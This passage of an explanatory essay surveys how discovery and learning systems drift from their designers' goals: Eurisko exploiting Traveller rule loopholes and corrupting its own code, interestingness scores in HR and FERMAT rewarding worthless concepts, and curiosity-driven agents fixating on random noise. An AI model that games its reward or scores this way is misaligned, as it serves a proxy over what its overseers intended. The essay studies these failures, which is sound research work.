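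The heuristic was a bad generalization that the program could act on, though it exaggerated a real pattern from Lenat's early runs. This case fits none of the four forms of drift, because the heuristic gained no unearned score. Johnson mentions another kind of bad mutant, a heuristic that did little except trigger itself again, which put the program in an endless loop.

Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, the loops that choose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic. He represented these loops as concepts so that the program could edit them. This helped it explain what it was doing and detect when a heuristic ran too slowly, but he reported that changes to the control code "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's inadequate understanding of programming and learning. Eurisko's useful self-modification was therefore narrower than its reputation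 suggests, because it could improve some of its heuristics and the vocabulary it wrote them in, but not the procedure for choosing what to do next.

Changes to ordinary Lisp functions went somewhat better. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko conjectured correctly that any two things that pass EQ also pass EQUAL. It then tried running EQ first inside EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise EQUAL became faster. The cause was a small bug in Interlisp-D, his version of Lisp, and its maintainers fixed the bug immediately.

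Eurisko also replaced EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code, following a heuristic to substitute any faster function that could "often" do the same job. Most of these replacements were bugs, though a few were improvements. Another dangerous substitution was a fast function for joining lists that overwrites one of them. Once Eurisko had identified which objects were Lisp atoms, the language's indivisible units, it could overwrite parts of them and wreck the environment it ran in. The heuristic measured how much time a change would save but not how often the new function would be wrong.

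### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller. Each player in the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under rules that ran to well over a hundred pages. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the fleet's design largely decided the result. A fleet could have up to 100 distinct ships, each with about 50 parameters. Each parameter had roughly ten possible values, so a single ship had about 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

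Lenat added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, covering weapons, types of damage and the rules of play. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. This was close to the design the game's makers had identified as optimal using a mathematical model. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules that would have predicted the winner. It checked the rules against earlier battles or against new fleets designed to differ on the point being tested, then used the rules that passed to guide further changes.

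Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of them of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small missile weapons. It could lose more ships than its opponent in most exchanges of fire and still win easily. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost about five. After two exchanges the opponent had 11 ships left to Eurisko's 70, and after four it had one left to Eurisko's 46.

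Some of Eurisko's best designs exploited quirks in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. It also gave most ships a single laser, which did little in combat but absorbed damage under the unrealistic system for distributing hits.

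Another feature came from an accident. In one simulation, the only survivor of a losing fleet was a small lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. Eurisko began to include a lifeboat in its fleets, along with a ship built to destroy any lifeboat an opponent might bring. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained that he could leave the lifeboat in front, withdraw and repair his other ships, and restart the battle as often as he needed to, and his opponent surrendered without fighting.

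The organizers banned repairs, which made the lifeboat nearly useless. According to Johnson, they announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko had kept a heuristic that the best choice in this game was usually near, but not at, an extreme. This heuristic quickly led it to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were fast and unarmoured, the reverse of the year before. Eurisko won again. Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 contest when he wrote his paper, but he later told Johnson that the organizers had asked him to stay away and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

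Lenat openly said that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" instead of principles of naval design. He did not think this was bad in itself, because "our goal was to win the tournament", so by his standard the program had not drifted from his intent. The game's designers saw it differently and rewrote the rules. If Lenat had wanted advice for a real navy, the same fleet from the same program would have been a clear failure.

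Lenat's statement of the goal came after both wins, but entering the tournament is good evidence that he wanted to win it. Eurisko's simulated battles followed the tournament's rules, so a design that did well in them was likely to do well in the contest.

### A weaker result in mathematics

Eurisko had no such opponent when it worked on mathematics. Lenat gave it AM's starting concepts from set theory and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. It spent about half its time repeating AM's results and finding useful new objects and operations. It split the other half about equally between concepts Lenat called "awful" and attempts to create new heuristics and slots.

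With number theory included, Eurisko had about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and judged 200 of them interesting. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic was that if a program will use an inverse function at least once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko drew this from cases such as factorization, which takes far longer than multiplication. This is sound advice for a programmer, but Lenat wrote that "sadly" the runs had produced no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

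Lenat told Johnson that the share of good concepts in AM's output dropped from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent after its first 200 discoveries. Eurisko's success rate of one in five is higher than that later figure, but the rates may not be comparable, because they depend on what each program counted as a candidate. The program and then "human inspection" determined which of Eurisko's concepts were interesting, and Lenat did not report who inspected them or by what standard. The tournaments were a more independent test, because Eurisko's opponents were trying to beat it and had no stake in its success.

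Eurisko did better at designing Traveller fleets than at elementary mathematics, but the fleets' objective score may not explain the difference. Lenat gave three other explanations. Many great minds had already worked on elementary mathematics, whereas hardly anyone had explored the possible Traveller fleets. He also suspected that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Finally, fleet design had more than twice as much computing time, 1,300 hours against 500.

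Eurisko's results in circuit design support his point about unexplored fields. It spent about ten times as long on three-dimensional microchips as on Traveller, and found an interesting device about once in every 500 plausible candidates. One simple device could compute two logical functions at once, and Lenat's group adopted it as the basic building block of its chip designs. James Gibbons, an expert at Stanford, had told them early on that they were working at too low a level of detail. Not every find was practical; Johnson quotes Lenat on a new memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

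### How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat usually left Eurisko running overnight and read the results in the morning. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". Over 1,300 hours, this comes to more than a hundred rounds of correction. He credited the first win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone.

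By Lenat's account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the importance of the rest and removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. His 60/40 split of the credit is an impression, and he reported no comparison run without his corrections. He also chose the starting fleet, used a cursor to direct Eurisko to the topic of games, and explained the repair trick in the final. In mathematics, he cleaned up most of the number theory concepts by hand, for example by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one.

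In the Traveller runs, a heuristic's Worth partly measured Lenat's opinion of it. A heuristic that exploited the scoring could run for perhaps 12 hours before someone who knew the project's purpose looked at it. We therefore can't infer from the published failures how often Eurisko would have drifted if left alone, and Lenat's regular weeding may have removed other cases before they became remarkable. The logs also contain signs of his intervention. On 20 March someone, presumably Lenat, interrupted the run and opened an editor on a heuristic for deleting any concept that "leads to lots of garbage".

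### What outsiders can check

When asked in later years, Lenat said he had kept no copy of the code. A password protected the files in Stanford's archive until his death. White_Flame reports that a user called seveno4 then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes". Lenat's code is now available in a repository with instructions for running it in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system he used. *What people are saying*, a page on the Medley project's website, mentions a video of Eurisko running on Medley.

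These efforts show that the program existed and still works. Neither the repository nor White_Flame reports a rerun that produced H59, a Traveller fleet or the heuristic that eliminated itself. The March 1981 logs are better evidence of how Eurisko behaved. They confirm that it recorded credit by name, used Worth to set priorities and could edit a Worth like any other slot. H59 does not appear in them. The numbered heuristics in the 29 March log stop at H19, and the heuristics Eurisko made itself have names such as H19-4, so H59 probably belongs to a later version.

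The Traveller work is also later. Lenat's record for the energy gun has a creation date of 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament, and he ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines. White_Flame found files related to Traveller in the archive, but they are not clearly separated from the rest. Even with the right version, a rerun would probably take a different course, because Eurisko chose many of its edits at random and Lenat would not be there each morning to decide which heuristics to keep.

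Other evidence does not depend on running the code. Hayes-Roth's three-page *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (1983) survives in Stanford's archive, with the computer scientists Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors. Lenat's figures are also at least consistent with those he gave Johnson, who reported about 10,000 simulated battles lasting two to 30 minutes each. Over 1,300 hours, that averages just under eight minutes a battle. The wins took place in public, and a gaming journal printed the full design of the 1981 fleet that year, so anyone with the original rulebooks can test how good the fleet was by fighting the battles again.

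## Do computed scores of interestingness match what mathematicians value?

Lenat's programs rated concepts with hundreds of interacting heuristics, and he judged much of the output himself, so outsiders could not easily tell how well the scores tracked mathematical value. Later researchers wrote scores that are short enough to examine. Two recent studies also tested scores against results that mathematicians had singled out. Some of the scores do much better than chance, but they are weak at choosing which new definition to adopt and which version of a theorem to keep, and a discovery system has to make both choices constantly.

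### Graffiti's test for a new conjecture

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, makes conjectures mainly about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Fajtlowicz gave it well-known invariants, numbers that stay the same however a graph is drawn. One is the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that joined nodes always differ. Graffiti conjectures that one invariant, or a sum of several, never exceeds another, and checks each conjecture against a database of graphs.

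Most inequalities of this kind are useless even if they are true, because a known inequality is at least as strong. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey published in 2000, describe the "Dalmatian" heuristic that Fajtlowicz used to remove them. Graffiti keeps a new upper bound only if, for at least one graph in its database, the bound is lower than every earlier bound on the same invariant. (The survey's formula also lets ties through, but its explanation requires a stronger bound.)

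Suppose the database holds three graphs and Graffiti has already conjectured that a graph's chromatic number is at most its largest degree (the most edges at any node) plus one. The last three columns show candidates for a new bound.

| Graph | Chromatic number | Largest degree + 1 | Number of nodes | Nodes on the longest path | Triangles + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
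| Chain of four nodes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Star with four outer nodes | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Graffiti rejects the number of nodes as a bound because, although correct, it is never lower than the existing bound. It keeps the longest path, which gives 3 for the star, where the existing bound gives 5.

The number of triangles plus two also passes, and it equals the chromatic number for all three graphs. But this bound is false in general, since a ring of five nodes has no triangles and needs three colours. Until someone adds a counterexample like this ring, the false conjecture blocks all other upper bounds on the chromatic number, including true ones, because none can be lower than the true value. Fajtlowicz reduced this risk by building the database out of counterexamples to earlier conjectures.

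The rule has an advantage over most interestingness measures because it can make the program stop, which is easier to notice than drift. Each new bound has to be closer to the true value for some graph than the best existing bound is. If the invariants are whole numbers, a fixed database therefore allows only a limited number of conjectures about each one, after which Graffiti has to stop until someone adds a graph.

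But the rule only checks that a bound adds information about the stored graphs. Fajtlowicz largely determined whether anyone would want that information, because he chose the invariants, discarded conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to other graph theorists. Colton and colleagues counted over 60 papers on Graffiti's conjectures. That is good evidence that mathematicians found the conjectures worth working on, but it reflects Fajtlowicz's choices as well as the program's output. The survey also attributes part of the success to the type of conjecture, since many invariants are slow to compute and any bound on them is useful.

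### HR's measures and the worthless concepts they favour

HR, which Colton and his colleagues named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, invents concepts as well as conjectures. It stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new concepts by applying simple rules to the tables. For example, one rule turns a table of divisors into a count of each number's divisors, and another picks out the numbers with exactly two, the primes. A single concept can often lead to about 20 others, so HR uses a score to choose which to build on. Colton, Bundy and Walsh explain in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics* that the score is a weighted sum of several measures, with weights the user sets, and that HR usually re-ranks its concepts after every ten new ones.

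The table below defines five measures and gives, for each, a worthless concept that would score well if the program knew the numbers from 1 to 100. Novelty, parsimony and comprehensibility are HR's own measures, though its developers first called comprehensibility "complexity". Applicability is a general notion that the survey found in several programs. The survey has no measure called productivity, so that definition comes from *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which lists productivity among HR's measures.

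| Measure | What raises the score | Worthless concept that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Few other concepts sort the known objects into the same groups | Being 17, 58 or 91 |
| Parsimony | The table of examples is small | Being an even prime |
| Applicability | A large share of the known objects are examples | Being equal to itself |
| Comprehensibility | The program built the concept in few steps | Having at least one divisor |
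| Productivity | The program has used the concept to build a large share of its theory | Being equal to n + 0, if the program keeps building on it |

Novelty is easy to achieve because there are 2⁹⁹ ways to sort 100 numbers into two groups, and almost all of them are arbitrary. The novelty formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print gives higher scores to less novel concepts, because it calculates the share of concepts in the theory that have the same examples as the one being scored. In a theory of 100 concepts, each of ten concepts with the same examples would score 0.10, while a concept with unique examples would score only 0.01. This may be a misprint, but if their program used the formula as printed, their novelty results can't be used to judge HR's measure.

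Concepts that score high on parsimony tend to score low on applicability, and there are worthless concepts at both extremes, such as being an even prime, which is true of only one number, and being equal to itself, which is true of every number. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate even primes as interesting because it can conjecture that 2 is the only one, while another might rate them as dull because they have a single example.

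Adding the measures together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose HR starts from a table of divisors and each of its three measures is a simple inverse. There are 25 primes up to 100, and defining them takes two steps. Assuming no other concept groups the numbers the same way, primes score 1/25 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.54. Even primes have one example and take four steps, so they score 1 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.25. A user could change the weights to put primes first, but only by already knowing which concept should rank higher.

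Productivity differs from the other measures because it depends on the program's own past choices. If a program happens to build ten concepts on "equal to n + 0", that concept becomes productive, so the program builds on it again. This feedback loop can start even when the mathematics is uninteresting.

HR also scored concepts by what it could prove about them. When two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that they were equivalent and passed the conjecture to Otter, a theorem-proving program. HR rated the resulting theorem as surprising if it had built the two concepts in very different ways, and as difficult if the proof was long. Concepts in surprising or difficult theorems scored higher. This method is closer to how mathematicians judge a concept, because it depends on what follows from its definition.

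HR gave no credit for difficulty to conjectures it could neither prove nor refute. As a result, a concept could lose priority because it was connected to a hard open problem. Colton and colleagues knew that these open conjectures were probably the most interesting ones, but they accepted the mismatch between score and interest because HR could do little with such conjectures.

HR's best-known find is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For instance, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. An online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not include them, and Colton and his colleagues at first thought they were new. They later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. This is modest evidence in HR's favour, because people had independently chosen to study the same concept. By the time of the survey, HR had found 14 sequences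 that were missing from the encyclopedia and that Colton and his colleagues considered interesting.

Acceptance by an encyclopedia that already held over 47,000 sequences is a low standard, and people picked these sequences from HR's larger output. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton sets a higher standard, arguing that a new concept with no interesting provable properties and no obvious application may be an invention but is unlikely to count as a discovery. Refactorable numbers have some provable properties. For example, all the odd ones are squares, and no refactorable number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). Whether those properties are interesting enough is a matter of judgement that HR's measures can't settle.

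### Testing scores against a number theory textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to learn a score for interestingness instead of writing one by hand, so they built FERMAT, a software environment modelled on HR. They contrast it with systems such as Graffiti and its later relative TxGraffiti, which make conjectures about graphs and invariants that people supply. FERMAT can also define new concepts. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it uses the theorem prover Z3 to try to settle the conjectures.

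To test a score in number theory, the researchers run FERMAT for 60 seconds with a fixed procedure that uses the score to choose its actions. They then count how many of 180 target entities the run has produced. The targets come from an introductory number theory textbook and include concepts, theorems and open conjectures such as Goldbach's. This list records what the researchers wanted the system to find; it predates each run and is separate from the score that guides the run. AM and Eurisko never had such a clear test in mathematics.

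The researchers compared random choice and HR's measures with 64 scoring programs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They also evolved scores by having a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, repeatedly rewrite the programs that had found the most targets. One version used an existing method, FunSearch. Another, EvoAbstract, also saved useful pieces of code from successful programs for later programs to reuse. The table gives the average number of targets found from two starting points. The first contains only zero, equality and adding one, and the second also has basic arithmetic and divisibility.

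| Score | Minimal start | Arithmetic start |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4o, average program | 5.26 | 6.46 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 |
| FunSearch, best program | 10.23 | 22.41 |
| EvoAbstract, best program | 9.62 | 23.98 |

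Comprehensibility was the only one of HR's measures that clearly beat random choice, and combining it with the others made the results worse. This is partly because an introductory textbook consists mainly of simple concepts. Parsimony here counted a concept's inputs and outputs instead of the size of its table. Most concepts had few of either, so the measure barely distinguished between them. The researchers defined productivity but reported no score for it.

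Starting from arithmetic, searches guided by the evolved scores found about five times as many targets as random choice did. They found only about 13 percent of the list, though each run lasted just a minute. EvoAbstract's results varied widely between runs, so its small lead over FunSearch may be due to chance.

The comparison also somewhat overstates how good the evolved scores are. The researchers evolved them to find the same 180 targets used to measure success, so they may be less useful in a different part of mathematics. Picking the best program also exaggerates its performance, because some of its apparent advantage may be luck. Each evolution tested at least 128 programs, with 16 runs each. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 3, as several of the baselines do, the best of 128 equally good programs would appear to find almost two more targets than it really does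 on average. That could explain most of the lead over comprehensibility from the minimal start, but not the lead of about 14 targets from the arithmetic start.

GPT-4o's programs did little better than random choice on average. Many of them gave high scores to concepts that had taken many steps to build or had many connections to others. Some early concepts that were irrelevant to the targets therefore scored very high. FERMAT then built more on those concepts, in what Tsoukalas and colleagues describe as a cascade away from the target list. This is probably the same feedback loop as with productivity, since every concept built on an early one gives it another connection. A language model can thus write a plausible definition of "interesting" that is nearly useless for guiding a search. Evolution helped, even with a smaller model writing the programs, because it tested each definition against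 the targets.

The best evolved scores had a related fault in that they rated equality too highly. Equality is valuable at the start because a program needs it to define many other concepts. For example, a divides b if some multiple of a equals b. But equality continued to score highly after it had served this purpose, and FERMAT filled its theory with redundant or vacuous statements. Trivial examples would be that every number has a number equal to it, or that a number equal to a prime is prime.

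This is score mismatch, because the researchers wanted a meaningful theory. They didn't report how many statements were vacuous, so we don't know how much of a run these statements took up. The reward probably contributed to the problem, because it gave one point for each target and no penalty for anything else. A score that led to some targets early could still win even if the rest of the minute produced nothing useful.

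Clutter made later discoveries harder, but the reward reflected this only indirectly. Some concepts, such as primality, are bottlenecks because many later targets depend on them. In these experiments, by the time a run had defined primes, its theory was so large that the run rarely produced anything valuable from them. Checking every pair of definitions for equivalence would have removed some duplicates, but this took too much computing as the theory grew.

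### Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used a much larger record of mathematicians' choices. Gangloff studied 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Contributors often list a file's main results at its top, and 3,205 of the theorems appear in such lists. Gangloff also looked at theorems on four curated lists, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems, and at theorems whose documentation gives them a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

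The study assumes that mathematicians are more likely to single out theorems they find more interesting. This assumption is reasonable but imperfect, as Gangloff acknowledges. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and well-known authors get more of their results cited and named.

For each theorem, Gangloff computed 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the number of assumptions, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and the mix of subfields its proof draws on. A statistical model learned from some files how much weight to give each feature, then made predictions for other files. For comparison, a language model rated each theorem's significance from 0 to 9 based on its statement, with the name hidden.

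The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one that they did not. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two main results score 9 and 5, and three other theorems score 7, 4 and 2. The main result scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a main result with another theorem, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gangloff made these comparisons within each subfield and averaged them.

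| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

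The score in the first row, which some recent systems use alone, favors short statements that need long proofs, because they seem to contain a lot of mathematics. But Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can also score well, whereas Euclid needed only a few lines to prove that there are infinitely many primes. For example, someone could prove that 1,000,003 is prime by dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000, but few people would find the short statement or its long proof interesting.

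Other single scores have similar exceptions. A reformulation may add no new fact but still have great value because it shortens many later proofs. A dull generalization is new, but its proof is a routine adaptation of the old one. Even the difficulty a program has in proving a theorem may depend as much on the program as on the theorem.

The features do better together than any one alone, and adding the judge improves the result further. The judge seems to contribute knowledge of which theorems mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks, which can't be inferred from a theorem's structure. Both the judge and a larger model that Gangloff used as a check were open models from 2024, so these numbers probably underestimate what the best models of late 2026 could do.

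Gangloff also tested whether the scores merely reflected fame. The combined features and the judge both gave high ranks to theorems that curators added to the lists up to two and a half years after the date of the data used to train the feature weights. In a separate test on research papers, both did better on papers that appeared after the language models were released than on older ones, so memory of the papers can't explain their success.

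The features also depend heavily on formal proofs, which record every earlier result a theorem relies on. Ordinary papers leave most of these links implicit. In those papers, the features of a theorem's statement barely predicted which results the authors put in their introduction, with an AUROC of 0.529, compared with 0.669 for the judge. The most informative features are therefore largely unavailable to systems that write ordinary mathematical prose.

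An AUROC of 0.8 may also be less useful than it sounds. Only about 1.4 percent of the theorems in the study are marked as main results. AUROC compares random pairs of marked and unmarked theorems, but a discovery system would act on the few candidates with the highest scores. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.783 means that about 14 percent of the top-scoring 1 percent would be main results, or about 17 percent with the judge included. Both shares are at least ten times what chance would give, but around five out of six top candidates would still be unmarked.

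### New definitions and close variants

A discovery system also has to invent definitions, and the features were much less useful for those. Mathlib's contributors had marked 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. In predicting which ones they had marked, the features known when someone writes a definition reached an AUROC of only 0.609, and the judge reached 0.549. When Gangloff applied weights learned from theorems to definitions, the AUROC was 0.522, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

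Later use predicted the main definitions better, with an AUROC of 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. This makes sense, because people adopt a definition for the theorems it allows them to state and prove. But a system has to choose its definitions before those theorems exist. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions in Mathlib would become heavily used over the following years. The features of a definition added nothing once the model included how much people already used it.

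Gangloff suggests that a discovery system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. In Mathlib, however, many people with their own aims decide which definitions to use, whereas a discovery system would decide for itself. Use would then be the same as HR's productivity measure and carry the same risk of a feedback loop. The idea might work if the system counted only uses that helped to prove something people had independently asked for.

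The second hard choice is between versions of a theorem. One version of Euclid's theorem is that for every number there is a larger prime. A program could also record that there is a prime larger than 1,000, or the original theorem with an unnecessary assumption. All of these are true, and a program that builds new candidates by editing old ones will produce many more such variants than truly new theorems.

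Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write variants of each, including special cases, weaker or more general versions, and trivial changes. Another program proved the variants, so the original could not be identified by ruling out false statements. The task was to pick the original from a group of typically six candidates.

The weights learned from Mathlib's main results picked the original in 28 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for random choice. Gangloff attributes this poor result mainly to statement length. Across the library, greater length helps to distinguish main results from small lemmas. Within a group, though, weaker and more general versions are often longer than the original, so a preference for longer statements favours the wrong candidate.

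New weights were trained specifically on originals and variants. With trivial variants removed, they picked the original in 62 percent of groups, against 45 percent for the judge and 26 percent for random choice. But nearly all of this success came from features that measured how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. That text was written to lead up to the original theorem, so it helped identify the original. A system deciding what to add to its own store would have no such text.

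Without those features, and with trivial variants included, the new weights picked the original in 33 percent of groups, about the same as the judge. This small advantage over chance did not carry over to new types of variant. Gangloff trained the weights on all but one type and tested them on the one left out, after also removing features that counted a theorem's arguments. The weights scored the original above a weaker version in 55 percent of pairs and above a more general version in 56 percent, where guessing would give 50, but above a special case in only 16 percent. The weights reflected how the language model writes variants instead of what makes the original better.

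### From predicting choices to guiding a search

Gangloff did not run a discovery system on any of these scores, so we can only infer how they would behave if a program optimized them. The main reason for doubt is that every theorem in Mathlib is one that a contributor thought worth writing and a reviewer accepted. The unmarked theorems are mostly useful lemmas, so the study measured how well the scores separate important theorems from useful ones. A discovery system also has to reject an enormous number of true statements that nobody would bother to write down. The test on variants comes closest to this task, and the scores did poorly on it.

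Optimization could also break the link between the features and value, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The weights favour theorems with proofs that are long relative to their statements, deep chains of earlier results and links to several subfields. In a library written by people, these features usually reflect what the theorem needed, because contributors have little reason to make a proof more complicated than necessary. A program rewarded for these features could add them unnecessarily. For example, it could prove that 1,000,003 is prime using unneeded results from topology and probability, which would raise the score without changing the theorem.

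Gangloff's method would limit the damage because it converts each feature to a percentile within its subfield, so a proof that is a million times longer than usual gains little more than one that is merely among the longest. The plain ratio of proof length to statement length has no ceiling, and a program could raise it indefinitely by using trial division to check larger and larger primes. Even with percentiles, a program could still push several features to the top at once. A judge that reads the proof might notice the padding, which is a good reason to combine a judge with the percentile scores, but the study did not test a judge against proofs written to fool it.

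FERMAT has the opposite limitation. Tsoukalas and colleagues let scores guide a search, which revealed the problem with equality. But they measured success against a fixed list of known results, so a new concept would have received no credit even if every number theorist admired it. A more informative experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could run a discovery system on a learned score for a long time and ask mathematicians to rate samples of its output from different stages, without seeing the scores. If the ratings fell while the scores stayed high, the system would have drifted, whereas a fall in both would mean it had run out of good ideas, as AM did.

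## Why do curiosity-driven agents get stuck on noise?

Many reinforcement learning researchers use the agent's own prediction error as a simpler measure of surprise than HR's. Using this error as an intrinsic reward leads agents to new places in most video games, but it can also keep an agent in front of something random, such as television static, that it can never learn to predict.

Designers add a curiosity reward when outside reward is too rare to learn from. An agent that never reaches its goal gets no signal about which of its actions were good. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and deadly obstacles, has 24 rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room only once every few million.

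Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted curiosity to help an agent explore its environment and learn skills that might be useful later. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, they wrote that a good exploration policy visits as many states as possible even without a goal. They also called it undesirable for an agent to stay curious about leaves moving in a breeze, because the leaves make no difference to the agent. Researchers can measure how much of a map an agent covers without looking at its intrinsic reward, so the evidence of drift can be much better for curiosity-driven agents than for AM or Eurisko.

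### A coin flip that never stops paying

A neural network called a forward model takes the agent's current observation and its action, and predicts the next observation. The reward is the squared error of this prediction:

reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

The double bars mean that we square the error in each number of the observation and add up the results. The forward model trains on what the agent sees, so the agent gets less reward from a predictable place each time it visits.

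Suppose an observation is a single number. A corridor always shows 1, while a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model starts by predicting 0.5 in both places, and each visit to the corridor halves the model's error there.

| Visit | Prediction in the corridor | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
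| 10 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.25 |

The reward at the screen can't fall because 0.5 is already the best prediction. Any other prediction q has a higher average squared error, 0.25 + (q − 0.5)². Over 100 visits, the agent gets a total reward of 0.33 from the corridor and 25 from the screen. A new corridor would give as much reward as the screen on the first visit, but the agent would have to find another new one at every step to match the screen's total.

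A rare outside reward may not be enough to draw the agent away from the screen. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 350 steps away and the agent discounts rewards by 1 percent per step, a common setting. The goal is then worth 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 0.03, while staying at the screen forever, for a curiosity reward of 0.25 per step, is worth 0.25/0.01 = 25. Even if the designers weight curiosity at a hundredth of the outside reward, the screen is still worth more than the goal, at 0.25.

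Television static gives an agent far more reward than one coin flip. An image of 42 × 42 random black and white pixels, the size Pathak and colleagues used, is equivalent to 1,764 coin flips. An agent that tries to predict the raw pixels would receive a reward of 441 per step, or 0.25 per pixel.

Getting stuck on noise is a case of score mismatch, and it happens because prediction error has more than one cause. Burda and colleagues list four: too few similar examples, randomness in what the model has to predict, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore further.

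### Schmidhuber's warning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, described both the idea and the problem more than 25 years before these experiments. His *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) suggested rewarding a controller for actions that increase its model's knowledge of the world. In the version he developed in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the reward depended on the mismatch between the model's predictions and reality, so it measured the model's lack of knowledge even though the stated aim was to increase that knowledge.

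In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that in a partly random environment, a controller rewarded for prediction error would focus on the "inherently unpredictable" parts and keep earning reward although its model could not improve. He noted a related problem with things that are predictable in principle but very hard to learn, since a sensible learner would start with easier ones. His solution was to reward learning progress instead of error. Pathak and colleagues knew of this proposal but thought nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they looked for a better way to use prediction error.

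### How the intrinsic curiosity module filters out leaves

Pathak and colleagues divided everything that can change an agent's view into three groups: things it controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted the reward to depend only on the first two groups. Writing a filter by hand for every environment would be impractical, so they trained a neural network to do the filtering.

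The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, turns each image into a list of features, 288 numbers in the experiments. An inverse model uses the features of two successive images to predict which action the agent took between them, and training adjusts the features to improve this prediction. Moving leaves give no clue about the agent's action, so training does not push the features to include them. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the agent's reward is proportional to the squared error of this prediction.

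The module worked well in a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the version with ICM learned to reach it every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in two of three training runs. With 40 percent of the image replaced by white noise, ICM still solved the 270-step task most of the time. A version that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the task without the noise.

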